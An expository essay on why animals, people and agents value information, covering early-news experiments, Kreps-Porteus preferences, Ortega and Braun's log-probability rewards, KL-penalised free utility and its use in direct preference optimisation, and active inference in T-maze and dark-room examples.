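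To test whether the monkeys wanted advance news because it helped them get ready to drink, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka added a second symbol that always revealed the amount well before the water came. The monkeys now chose only between learning the amount early and learning it slightly later. They still chose to learn early, and when the experimenters swapped the colours, the monkeys switched their choices to match. The researchers also recorded from 47 neurons that they identified as probably dopamine cells. Cells that responded to cues predicting more water also responded to cues predicting information, and the response to information was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference for early information.

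People behave similarly. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 565 people chose between gambles for small sums, and some gambles revealed their result in advance. Participants chose the informative gamble 69% of the time and gave up an average of one cent for it, or 17% of a typical gamble's expected payment. Four monkeys playing for juice also valued the information. In two of them, the researchers recorded from the lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, and found cells that combined the value of juice and information into one signal. Applying a weak current there made the monkeys choose as if the offer on the screen were worth less.

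Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *When knowledge hurts*, tested whether people would accept pain in exchange for information. Forty people watched coin tosses that won them one of two amounts, and could learn which amount only by accepting a burst of heat on the forearm. They kept the winnings whether or not they accepted the heat. They accepted even the high level of pain, at an average of 45.8°C, in nearly half of the trials that offered it.

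These people valued information, but not in proportion to the number of bits they received. Each of Bode's tosses resolved one bit of uncertainty, yet participants accepted pain more readily when the two amounts were further apart or when both were larger. In the 2024 gambling study, people paid an average of 1.06 cents for news of uncertain results and 0.72 cents for news of results that were already certain, where the expected information gain is zero. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some participants wanted confirmation that they would receive the money.

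### A final value or a proxy

One interpretation of these results is that animals and people value information as an end. Another is that they follow habits or instincts that helped them in the past, and that experimenters have put them in a rare situation where these don't help.

Ajuwon and colleagues develop the second interpretation in detail with a model of starlings that does not require the birds to desire knowledge. In the model, early news almost always helps in the wild, because a bird that learns that a patch holds no food can leave at once, whereas in the laboratory it has to wait out the delay anyway. The model predicts that starlings will choose informative options even when they lose a lot of food by doing so, and both starlings and pigeons choose the informative option when it yields only a fifth as much food as the alternative.

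Animals may instead want good news, not information. A signal that regularly precedes food becomes attractive in itself, and if bad news deters an animal less than good news attracts it, the animal will choose the informative option. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* develops a related idea for people, who may enjoy looking forward to a prize once they know it is coming. Pigeons fit this account, since they do not work for signals that predict only bad outcomes. Rats fit it less well, because they prefer the informative option even when no conspicuous signal predicts the food. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, found both motives in monkeys. Goldfish showed no preference, although they had learned how the options worked.

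A creature can value something for itself even if it evolved to do so because the thing was useful. People evolved a taste for sweetness because sugar supplies energy, but someone who enjoys a calorie-free sweetener isn't mistaken about how much energy it contains. In the same way, monkeys and people may want information for itself because their ancestors benefited from it. Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), in *Why do we seek information about the future?*, support this account of how the desire arose. They modelled the problems that information helps to solve in natural environments and found that the values people and animals place on seemingly useless information are well suited to solving them. The sensitivity to stakes in Bode's experiment also makes sense on this account, because news about a large prize is usually more useful than news about a small one.

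The best interpretation is that monkeys and people have come to value information as an end, but in ways that still reflect its usefulness. The evidence for this is much weaker in pigeons and starlings.

### Preferences about when uncertainty ends

Someone who pays for useless news seems to violate expected utility theory, since the news leaves the probabilities of all the prizes unchanged. In 1978 the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus showed how to represent such preferences with a utility theory. They relaxed the reduction condition, which says that only the final probabilities matter. In their theory, an agent may value a lottery resolved today differently from one with the same prizes and probabilities resolved tomorrow. The usual axioms still hold for lotteries resolved on the same day, and the agent's plans remain consistent over time.

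The agent evaluates its prospects backwards from the end. Let *v* be the value, by tomorrow's standards, of the prize it will get, and let an increasing function *f* convert tomorrow's values into today's. If the agent learns the result today, it averages after converting, and if it learns tomorrow, it averages before:

news today: E[f(*v*)]  news tomorrow: f(E[*v*]).

When *f* is a straight line, the two are equal and the agent has no preference about timing, as in ordinary expected utility. If *f* curves upwards, the agent prefers early news. For example, if f(*v*) = *v*² and the agent is equally likely to get a prize worth 1 or 3, news today is worth (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and news tomorrow is worth 2² = 4. If *f* curves downwards, the agent prefers to wait and would turn down free news that it couldn't act on, as some people do with medical tests.

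The theory fits some of the experimental results well. It applies directly to the monkeys' choice between immediate and slightly delayed news. With f(*v*) = *v*³, the premium for early news also grows with both the gap between the prizes and their average, as Bode and colleagues found. The premium is 6 for prizes of 1 and 3, and 9 for prizes of 2 and 4, whereas a fixed reward per bit would give the same premium in both cases. However, this agreement is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because the theorist can choose *f* to suit the data.

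Kreps and Porteus's agent cares only about news of things that affect its own later utility, and it would give up nothing to confirm a prize that was already certain. It also wouldn't work on a puzzle whose solution didn't affect what it received. To represent a taste for solving such puzzles, we have to count the knowledge itself as an outcome, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows.

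## Turning a utility function into log-probabilities

For the agents discussed so far, utility and probability are separate. A hiker has one number for how much she dislikes getting wet and another for how likely rain is, and a forecast changes only the second. Ortega and Braun propose a link that lets us calculate either number from the other. If they are right, every utility function is already a measure of information, up to a change of units.

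They start from the idea that a system prefers the histories it tends to produce, and turn it into three requirements on r(*x* | *y*), the reward of an event *x* given that *y* has happened:

- *Real-valued*: every reward is a real number.
- *Additive*: the reward of two events together is the reward of the first plus the reward of the second given the first. The reward of having coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant for someone who already has the coffee. Two coffees need not be worth twice as much as one, because the second reward is conditional on the first coffee.
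- *Consistent*: one event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable, even if the two events occur under different conditions.

They prove that only one kind of function meets all three:

r(*x* | *y*) = k log P(*x* | *y*), with k > 0.

The constant k only sets the unit. With k = 1 and natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

The proof uses an argument that Claude Shannon used for entropy. By the third requirement, an event's reward depends only on its probability *p*, so we can write it as g(*p*). If *n* events each have probability *p* given the ones before them, their joint probability is *pⁿ*. By additivity, their joint reward is *n* times the reward of one, so g(*pⁿ*) = *n* g(*p*). If an event of probability 1/2 has a reward of −1, events of probability 1/4 and 1/8 must have rewards of −2 and −3. An event of probability 0.1 falls between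 1/8 and 1/16, so its reward lies between −3 and −4. Ten such events in a row have a probability between 2⁻³³ and 2⁻³⁴, so each has a reward between −3.3 and −3.4. Longer series narrow the range around log₂ 0.1, or about −3.32, which is the only value that fits them all.

Information content is −log P, so this reward is the negative of the information content. A certain event has the highest possible reward, 0, and all other events have negative rewards. In *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, Ortega and Braun (2010) allow an arbitrary constant to be added, since only differences in utility matter, but this doesn't change the ranking of events.

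### From utilities to probabilities

A designer usually has utilities and not probabilities. Ortega and Braun's second theorem covers this case. It starts with a desirability d(ω) for each outcome ω, where the desirabilities have some upper limit. To convert them, we choose a positive scale parameter α, exponentiate, and divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

P(ω) = exp(α d(ω)) / Σ exp(α d(ω′)),

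where the sum runs over all outcomes ω′. The logarithm of this probability is α d(ω) plus a constant, so the rewards are the original desirabilities with a new unit and a new zero. For three outcomes with desirabilities 2, 1 and 0, two choices of α give:

| Outcome | Desirability | Probability (α = 1) | Reward (α = 1) | Probability (α = 2) | Reward (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0.867 | −0.14 |
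| Second | 1 | 0.245 | −1.41 | 0.117 | −2.14 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | −2.41 | 0.016 | −4.14 |

An agent with these desirabilities is indifferent between the second outcome and an even chance of the first or third. Both columns of rewards preserve this indifference, since −1.41 is halfway between −0.41 and −2.41, and −2.14 is halfway between −0.14 and −4.14. The conversion therefore does not change the agent's choices between lotteries over the three outcomes.

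The requirement that probabilities sum to one fixes utility's arbitrary zero, but nothing fixes its unit. The two sets of probabilities in the table express the same preferences, so even complete knowledge of the agent's preferences would not determine whether the third outcome has an information content of 2.41 or 4.14 nats. By analogy with physics, Ortega and Braun call 1/α the temperature. At temperatures near zero, the best outcome has almost all the probability, and at very high temperatures all outcomes are about equally probable. An observer could estimate α by watching how often the agent brings about each outcome, but the agent's preferences alone do not determine those frequencies.

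An upper limit on utility is also not quite enough. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) gives the example of a utility of 1 for every possible number of paperclips. Utility never exceeds 1, but the formula sums over infinitely many outcomes, so the sum is infinite and every probability would be zero. Ortega and Braun's 2010 paper avoids the problem by assuming finitely many outcomes. Wentworth instead skips dividing by the sum and compares outcomes only by the difference in their information contents, which stays finite.

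### What the converted probabilities describe

The probabilities in the table are not the agent's beliefs. An agent choosing between lotteries has a distribution *p* for what will happen, and the conversion adds a second distribution *q* made from its utilities. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, write the relation between them, for α = 1, as

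expected utility = Σ *p* log *q* + log Z,

where Z is the sum that we divided by. The first term is minus the average information content of the outcome, with the outcomes drawn from *p* and the information content calculated from *q*. To maximise expected utility is therefore to minimise the average length of a description of the world, in a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the outcomes the agent likes best. In the example, the ideal code lengths are 0.59, 2.03 and 3.47 bits.

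An agent that could choose freely would pick the first outcome every time, at 0.59 bits, because producing the three outcomes in the proportions 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 would raise the average to 1.20 bits. To behave like *q*, the agent needs some other reason to vary its choices, such as the penalty for departing from a default policy that Ortega and Braun (2011) add to expected utility in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*.

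The number of bits is also a poor guide to how much an agent has achieved. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, localdeity imagines a world whose state takes 100 bits to describe, and an agent that hates a random quarter of the states and likes the rest equally. Narrowing the world down to the states it likes satisfies the agent completely, but specifying one of those states still takes 99.58 bits. The code *q* can make the description of a hated state longer than that of a liked one by any number of bits, but only because we are free to raise α.

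Active inference, a theory of action that began in neuroscience, represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution, with no separate utility function. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) compares that distribution with one derived from a utility function. The two are equal only if the utility function is linear or if active inference allows each agent its own utility function. The second condition seems to reintroduce the separate utility function that the theory leaves out.

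### Utility as a density

Abbas's *An Information Theory For Preferences* attaches probabilities to increases in utility rather than to outcomes, so it needs no extra constant. It sets the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and that of the best at 1. The utility of a sum of money then rises from 0 to 1 as the sum grows, like a cumulative probability. Its slope, the *utility density*, is never negative and integrates to 1, so we can treat it as a probability distribution and calculate its entropy. For separate outcomes, the differences in utility between neighbouring outcomes replace the slope. For example, desirabilities of 2, 1 and 0 become utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with two differences of 0.5. Doubling the desirabilities doesn't change this result, because the rescaling removes the original unit and zero point.

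The entropy of a utility density measures how gradually utility rises. It is highest when utility is a straight line, so that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. It falls without limit as utility approaches a single step, as it would for a tenant who needs $500 for rent, gets nothing from a smaller sum, and gains nothing from a larger one. The tenant's lower entropy does not mean they know more about the world than someone whose utility is a straight line.

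Abbas mainly uses this entropy to fill gaps in what an analyst knows about someone's preferences. If the analyst knows only how a person ranks five outcomes, the assignment with the most entropy spaces their utilities equally, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Laplace similarly advised giving equal probabilities to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. The uncertainty here is the analyst's, and the person may be entirely sure of their own utilities.

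Thermodynamics offers a looser analogy. Economists ask when a utility function can represent a ranking of options. *Utility and entropy* (De Miguel, Mehta and colleagues, 2001) points out an "astonishing similarity" between this problem and that of when an entropy function can represent the order among the states of a physical system. Ortega and Braun cite this work as a forerunner of their own. But two functions can both represent orderings without there being a formula for converting one into the other, as with people's height and age.

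Abbas also requires that the utility of an outcome not depend on the probability of getting it, because beliefs and preferences are separate. Ortega and Braun's theorem violates this condition, since their third requirement makes utility depend only on probability.

### Whether the probable is desirable

If a lottery ticket has one chance in ten million of winning, the formula gives winning a reward of −16.1 and losing a reward of almost exactly 0. If a disease kills nine patients in ten, death has a reward of −0.11 and recovery −2.30. These rewards plainly misdescribe what ticket holders and patients want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* notes that the state of affairs someone most prefers need not be the most likely, whether it concerns the weekend's weather or the person's own acts.

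Ortega and Braun have a reply, which becomes clearer in their later papers. In the 2010 paper, they distinguish *propensities*, the probabilities with which a system produces its own outputs, from *plausibilities*, the probabilities it gives to its inputs. By 2011, they start from a decision-maker who can choose its probabilities freely and gives more probability to what it finds more desirable. The patient can't choose whether to recover, so the case is no longer a counterexample.

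The requirement is reasonable for choices from a fixed menu, since someone who takes tea on most mornings and coffee on a few probably likes tea more. But it fails, even for free choices, when it compares events under different conditions. A prisoner with only gruel to eat will eat it with probability 1, for a reward of 0. A diner who picks a favourite dish from a menu of three with probability 0.665 gets a reward of −0.41. The gruel is ranked above the favourite dish because the prisoner had nothing else to choose.

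The proof requires these comparisons. It assigns the same reward to every event in a series, each under a different condition, because the events have the same probability.

Events that the agent does not control are harder still. For an opponent who wants to harm the agent, Ortega and Braun reverse the third requirement, so that worse events for the agent are more probable. If the agent applies the original requirement to its environment, it treats the environment's moves as though they were its own, which Ortega and Braun describe as overly optimistic. To recover ordinary expected utility in a neutral environment, such as the weather, they have to weaken the link between the environment's probabilities and the agent's utilities until it disappears. The link therefore fails for observations, the events from which an agent learns.

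The other two requirements cause less trouble. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, an outcome that the agent would never choose has no real-valued reward. The theorem therefore excludes an agent that always takes the best option, but it covers one that nearly always does. Additivity is harmless by itself. In the 2011 paper, the reward of the croissant given the coffee is defined as the utility of having both minus the utility of having only the coffee, and additivity follows from this definition.

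However, additivity combined with the third requirement has an odd result. The reward of the croissant given the coffee is the logarithm of a probability, so it can never be positive. "Coffee and a croissant" therefore scores lower than "coffee" for anyone who is not certain to get the croissant, no matter how hungry they are.

### How desirable is "A or B"?

The croissant lowers the score because "coffee" covers two possibilities, coffee with a croissant and coffee without one, and the broader event is always at least as probable. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated broad events quite differently in his 1965 theory of decision. He took propositions as the objects of both belief and desire, and calculated the desirability of a proposition *p* from the different ways *pᵢ* in which it could be true:

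Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*pᵢ*) P(*pᵢ* | *p*).

Desirability is thus an average. If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" lies between that of A and that of B, inclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this *averaging* condition as the distinguishing mark of Jeffrey's theory.

Ortega and Braun's rewards violate it. With α = 1 in the table, "the second or the third outcome" has a probability of 0.335 and a reward of −1.09, which is higher than the reward of either the second outcome (−1.41) or the third (−2.41). Jeffrey's formula applied to the same numbers gives −1.68, which lies between the two. The conflict is clearest for "one of the three outcomes will happen", which is certain and so has a reward of 0. This is higher than the reward of even the best outcome, although the agent learns nothing from the statement.

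Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, defend a version of the averaging condition using an everyday sense of desirability, in which one event is more desirable than another if learning of it would please the agent more. In their example, Eve has sent a paper to a journal that may accept it, reject it or ask for a revision. News that the journal has either accepted or rejected the paper is worse than news of acceptance and better than news of rejection. But if acceptance has a probability of 0.2 and rejection 0.5, the logarithmic rewards are −1.61 for acceptance, −0.69 for rejection and −0.36 for "accepted or rejected", so the mixed news has the highest reward. Samet and Schmeidler also require that irrelevant detail make no difference. If Eve cares only about the decision, "accepted, and Alice was the editor" is as good as "accepted".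 Under the logarithmic rule, its reward is 0.69 lower if there was an even chance that Alice would handle the paper.

Reading "A or B" as a choice that the agent still has would explain why the logarithmic rule values it no lower than either option alone, but not why the rule values it higher than both. A perfect chooser offered the second and third outcomes would take the second, so the choice would be worth −1.41. The rule gives −1.09, which adds a bonus of 0.31 for the presence of an inferior option.

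A better defence is to apply the logarithm only to complete outcomes, which specify everything the agent cares about, and to use Jeffrey's average for broader events. The second theorem and the description-length interpretation still hold under this restriction. The first theorem no longer holds, because its proof depends on adding the rewards of incomplete events. The logarithm is then a convenient way to write a utility function, but no longer the only possible form for a reward.

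Jeffrey's theory also allows an exchange between probabilities and utilities. For three consequences ordered from worst to best, Samet and Schmeidler show that probabilities of 1/3 each, with utilities 0, 1/2 and 1, rank all events in the same way as probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with utilities 0, 3/4 and 1. The second pair makes the best consequence more probable but reduces its advantage in utility over the middle one. Rosas and colleagues give a general formula for such exchanges. Unlike Ortega and Braun's conversion, these exchanges never reduce the two functions to one, and a change in the probabilities always needs a compensating change in the utilities.

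### An agent coupled to an environment

Ortega and Braun apply their reward to an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment. The agent has a probability for each action it might take and a prediction for each observation it might receive. Its reward for a history is the logarithm of the probability that it gave to that history beforehand. On average, this equals

−(entropy of its actions) − (entropy of the observations) − (modelling error),

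where the modelling error is the KL divergence from the environment's true probabilities to the agent's predictions. An agent therefore scores well if it acts predictably in predictable surroundings that it understands. Over a long history the total usually falls without limit, so Ortega and Braun define utility as the average reward per step.

In the first simulation, the environment is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. The agent does not know the bias at first. After *t* tosses with *n* heads, it predicts heads with probability (*n* + 1)/(*t* + 2), a rule that goes back to Laplace, and it always calls the side it thinks more likely. Because its calls follow a fixed rule, their entropy is zero. The coin's entropy is 0.33 nats per toss, which the agent cannot change. The modelling error starts at 0.37 nats, when the agent predicts heads with probability 1/2, and falls towards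 zero as the tosses accumulate, so the expected reward per toss rises from −0.69 to about −0.33.

The improvement comes entirely from better predictions, not from calling the coin correctly. An agent that made the same predictions but always called tails would also act predictably, and it would earn the same reward while being wrong on 90% of its calls. Ortega and Braun can answer that such an agent evidently prefers to call tails. But then we cannot use the reward to judge whether an agent is succeeding at a task that somebody else has set.

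Their second simulation has the same weakness. In it, two players play matching pennies. Each shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each learns from the other's past moves, and both end up playing at random, which is the best strategy against a capable opponent. Each then has an action entropy and an observation entropy of 0.69 nats, for an expected reward of −1.39 per round. Suppose instead that the player who wants a match always shows heads. The opponent learns to show tails, and the player learns to expect it. With no uncertainty left, the player receives the maximum reward of 0 while losing every round.

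### A reward for the expected

The agent in the coin simulation has an instrumental reason to learn, because modelling error lowers its reward and better predictions earn it more on later tosses. The reward measures how well the agent predicts, not how much its predictions have improved, so an agent that knew the coin's bias from the start would earn more in total than one that had to discover it.

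The difference matters once the agent can choose what to observe. For example, it might choose between tossing a coin it knows has two heads and a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. Tossing the two-headed coin yields a reward of 0 and no information. The first toss of the other coin has an expected information gain of 0.53 bits but a reward of −0.69 nats, and even after the agent has learned the bias, each further toss yields an average reward of −0.33 nats. An agent with Ortega and Braun's reward would therefore toss the two-headed coin forever, while an agent rewarded for information gain would start with the other coin.

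Leon Lang, in a review of johnswentworth's post, raises the same difficulty by asking why people don't sit in a dark room where nothing happens if they act only to make the world predictable. The answer depends on where the probabilities come from. If they come from a utility function, as in the second theorem, an agent that dislikes dark rooms gives them a low probability, so sitting in one has a high information content for as long as it lasts. An agent that learns its probabilities from experience, as in the coin simulation, soon comes to expect the darkness and then gets the highest possible reward for staying.

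Reversing the sign would not reward learning either, because it would reward information content, which an agent can collect forever by tossing a fair coin.

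## Weighing preference against information in one quantity

A designer can keep utility and information as separate terms, express them in the same unit and add them up, instead of turning utility into information. Ortega and Braun subtract an information term that penalises an agent for changing its behaviour. In active inference, the information term has the opposite sign and rewards the agent for gaining information about the world.

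### Paying to depart from a default

Someone with savings to invest could compare funds forever, but would miss out on returns in the meantime. In their 2011 paper, Ortega and Braun measure the effort of such deliberation by how far it moves the agent's choice probabilities from their starting values. They take the idea from thermodynamics. If a gas particle could be anywhere in a box, halving the box's volume removes one bit of uncertainty about the particle's position and takes work. They argue that any physical decision-maker must do similar work to narrow down its options.

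Let P₀ be the agent's *default policy*, its choice probabilities before it deliberates, and let β be the price of one nat. The agent then chooses the policy P with the highest *free utility*:

J(P) = Σ P(*x*) U(*x*) − β Σ P(*x*) log [P(*x*)/P₀(*x*)].

The first sum is expected utility and the second is the KL divergence of the new policy from the default. To find the best policy, we write U(*x*) as β log exp(U(*x*)/β) and merge the sums:

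J(P) = β log Z − β KL(P ‖ P\*), where P\*(*x*) = P₀(*x*) exp(U(*x*)/β) / Z,

and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Only the KL divergence depends on P, and it is zero only when P equals P\*. The best policy is therefore the default multiplied by the exponentiated utility.

Suppose a commuter drives on 70% of days, cycles on 20% and walks on 10%. After some medical advice, she assigns these options utilities of 0, 1 and 2. Her best policy depends on β:

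| β | Drive | Cycle | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.986 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 |
| 10 | 0.671 | 0.212 | 0.117 |

At β = 1, the mixture has a free utility of 0.68. Keeping her old habits would give 0.40, and walking every day would give 2 − 2.30 = −0.30, because the penalty for changing her habits is larger than the utility of walking. As β approaches zero, she always takes the best option, as in ordinary expected utility theory, and as β grows without limit, she keeps to the default. If an option has a default probability of zero, she never takes it, however good it is.

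The KL divergence in free utility measures the change in the commuter's behaviour, not information gain, since she has learned nothing about the roads. If all options are equally likely by default, the penalty for departing from the default is also a bonus for varied choices, which looks like a reward for exploring. In *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, Ortega and Braun (2015) discuss both readings and offer an alternative to treating such terms as exploration bonuses, which is that they reflect the resources used to process information.

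### The same formula in language models

Developers often train a language model on a reward for responses that people like. Since the reward is only an estimate of what people like, a model that pursues it too hard may find odd responses that score well and read badly. Many developers therefore subtract β times the KL divergence from the original model. This is free utility with the original model π₀ as the default, so the best policy for a prompt *x* gives a response *y* the probability

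π(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(r(*x*, *y*)/β) / Z(*x*).

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford solved this equation for the reward, in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

r(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y* | *x*)/π₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log Z(*x*).

Nobody can compute Z(*x*), because it is a sum over all possible responses, but it is the same for any two responses to one prompt. In the usual model of human judgements, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards, so Z(*x*) cancels. Developers can then adjust the language model until its log-ratios predict people's choices, without a separate reward model. For example, if training raises the probability of A from 0.02 to 0.04 and lowers that of B from 0.04 to 0.02, the log-ratios differ by 1.39. With β = 1, this implies an 80% probability that a person prefers A.

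The Allen Institute for AI used the method as one stage in training its open Olmo 3 models in late 2025. Some developers have dropped the KL penalty when training models to reason. DAPO, a 2025 training method from ByteDance, omits it because such models are supposed to move far from their starting point.

Using a ratio partly solves the problem of treating probable outcomes as desirable. The prisoner who has only gruel eats it with probability 1 before and after any deliberation, so the gruel's log-ratio is 0. The diner picks a favourite dish with probability 0.665, up from a default of one third, so that dish's log-ratio is 0.69. But fully comparing the two menus also requires log Z for each, which cannot be determined from the probabilities. For the same reason, the log-ratios from direct preference optimisation can rank two responses to one prompt but not responses to different prompts.

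### Preferences as a distribution over observations

Active inference grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, according to which living things act so as to keep the surprisal of their observations low. Surprisal is usually too hard to compute, so the theory replaces it with an upper bound. For an observation *o*, a hidden state of the world *s* and a belief *q* about that state, the *variational free energy* is

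F = KL(*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s* | *o*)) − log *p*(*o*).

Changing *q* to lower F brings the belief closer to the correct Bayesian one, which is the theory's account of perception. Choosing actions requires a score for observations that the agent has not yet made. Friston and his co-authors proposed *expected free energy*, G, for this purpose. The agent's preferences enter as a probability distribution *p̃*(*o*) that is highest for the observations it wants. *Generalised free energy and active inference* accordingly treats reward as the log-probability of an observation. In its most common form, which Wei (2024) analyses in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, the expected free energy of a plan is

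G = −E[log *p̃*(*o*)] − E[KL(*q*(*s* | *o*) ‖ *q*(*s*))].

The agent prefers plans with low G. The first expectation in G measures how well the plan satisfies the agent's preferences, and the second is the expected information gain about the state of the world.

In *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) show that an agent without preferences chooses actions for information alone, as a scientist chooses experiments. If the information term is removed instead, the agent maximises expected utility, with log *p̃* as the utility function.

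### A maze with a cue

Friston and his co-authors introduced the standard test of expected free energy in 2015. A simulated agent starts at the junction of a T-shaped maze. A reward is equally likely to be in the left or the right arm, and a cue in a third place shows which. *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the agent plans two moves and cannot leave an arm once it has entered. The correct arm yields a reward with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. Only the outcome of the second move has a utility, which is 2 for a reward, −2 for a missing reward and 0 for anything else.

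Reading the cue shows which of two equally likely possibilities is true, so the information gain is 0.69 nats. An arm chosen blindly pays out half the time, so its expected utility is 0. Choosing it also gives some information, because a payout raises the probability that it is the correct arm from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected information gain is 0.37 nats.

The original method scores each sequence of moves in advance, without allowing for what the agent will have learned by the second move. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every plan, the scores are:

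| Plan | Expected utility | Information gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue, then cue again | 0 | 0.69 + 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Cue, then an arm | 0 | 0.69 + 0.37 | 1.06 |
| An arm, then stay | 0 | 0.37 + 0.37 | 0.74 |

Visiting the cue twice scores highest, although the second visit would reveal nothing new. Van de Laar and colleagues found the same preference in their simulations. The agent still behaves sensibly because it plans again after each move. Once it has read the cue, the indicated arm has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6, and there is no more information to gain about where the reward is.

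Sajid and colleagues report that an agent maximising expected utility in such a maze only exploits what it already knows. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) found a similar contrast in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. Across 200 runs, their agent with information terms visited the cue and found the reward every time. Two agents without those terms never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time.

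Good's theorem implies that utility alone gives an agent a reason to read the cue, although these results seem to show otherwise. An agent that plans to read the cue and then choose an arm has an expected utility of 1.6, against 0 for guessing, so it needs no bonus for information. The agents without information terms guessed because their plans could not specify different moves for different readings of the cue. In a harder grid world, an agent had to find a key and unlock a door, but walking around was enough to reveal both. Nuijten and colleagues' better agent without information terms succeeded there in 89% of runs, as often as the agent with them.

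Wei reaches a similar conclusion by comparing expected free energy with ideal planning. The original method plans as though the agent would learn nothing on the way, and the information term partly corrects this mistake. The term has the same role as the bonus that led the short-sighted agent to test an unknown lever. Wei proves a better performance guarantee with the term than without it, but the proof assumes that every observation has an expected information gain of at least 2 nats. The theorem therefore does not cover the T-maze, the field's standard example, because its cue supplies only 0.69 nats.

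Newer "sophisticated" versions of active inference do plan for what the agent will learn. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) compares the sophisticated method with the original in the limit where preferences outweigh everything else. The original maximises reward only one step ahead, while the newer method does so over any finite number of steps if its inferences are exact. Outside that limit, the newer agent counts useful information twice, once for the reward it leads to and once for its own sake.

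### The dark room

Lang asked why an agent that wants a predictable world doesn't sit in a dark room. This had long been an objection to the free energy principle, known as the *dark-room problem*. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that an animal's model of its own life includes food, warmth and activity. Suppose *p̃* gives being fed a probability of 0.95 and being hungry 0.05. An hour of hunger in the dark then has a surprisal of 3.00 nats, compared with 0.05 for an hour of being fed, so the animal goes out to look for food.

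The reply succeeds only because 0.95 expresses a preference, not a forecast. An animal shut in an empty room can be almost certain that it will be hungry and still have the same *p̃*. Researchers still disagree about how to describe such preferences. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) calls preferred outcomes prior beliefs, while *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) argues that desired outcomes should not count as prior knowledge. The second description is better because the reply to the dark-room problem depends on distinguishing preferences from forecasts.

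Information gain gives the animal another reason to leave, because it can learn little in a dark room. If the animal already knew everything about its surroundings, its expected information gain would be zero in every room, and only its preferences could give it a reason to move.

### Whether the information term follows from the theory

Supporters of active inference often count it as an advantage that curiosity follows from minimising free energy, whereas other designers add a curiosity bonus by hand. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) dispute this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* They extend variational free energy to future observations as directly as they can, by averaging it over the observations the agent predicts, and compare the result with expected free energy:

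free energy of the future = E[log *q*(*s* | *o*) − log *p̃*(*o*, *s*)]

expected free energy = E[log *q*(*s*) − log *p̃*(*o*, *s*)].

Expected free energy differs from the direct extension only in using the agent's belief before the observation instead of its belief afterwards. The difference between the two quantities equals the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is present "by construction".

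In their analysis, the direct extension even penalises information gain. Ordinary free energy has a matching penalty, which stops beliefs from moving further than the data require. This is sensible for data the agent already has, but an agent that chose its future observations this way would avoid learning. The penalty depends on how preferences enter *p̃*(*o*, *s*). If we write *p̃*(*o*, *s*) as *p̃*(*o*) *q*(*s* | *o*), the later beliefs cancel, and the direct extension ignores information instead of penalising it. The objection still holds, because neither version rewards learning.

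Millidge and colleagues suggest minimising the KL divergence between the agent's predicted and preferred futures. This produces the same information term from a simple starting point, but it also rewards observations that are unpredictable even when the agent knows the state of the world. An agent with no preference between heads and tails would choose to toss a coin it knows to be fair over looking at one on the table that it already knows is heads up, although it would learn nothing about either coin.

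Later work has not derived the term from free energy alone. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) examines two ways of setting up the theory. The first yields all the usual formulas for expected free energy, but nobody had justified its starting point, and it restricts what an agent can prefer. For example, if a warning light is wrong 10% of the time in every state, the predicted probability of a green light cannot exceed 0.9, so a preference distribution that gives it 0.95 is ruled out. The second has a known justification but does not yield the split into preference and information gain.

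Nuijten and colleagues leave variational free energy unchanged and add "epistemic priors" to the agent's model of the world. One of these priors gives higher probability to observations from which the agent would learn more about the model's unknown parameters. Minimising variational free energy in the altered model then yields expected free energy plus a cost for changing beliefs. The proof is sound, but it starts from priors that the researchers chose to produce this result, so the designer still specifies the preference for information. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the method to more kinds of unknown parameter. This extension also needs a separate correction to cancel a reward for random actions.

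*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* makes the choice more explicit by treating information gain as a requirement. The designer has to decide the minimum information gain instead of its weight, and the algorithm calculates the weight needed for the plan to meet that minimum. If the plan would meet the minimum anyway, the weight is zero.

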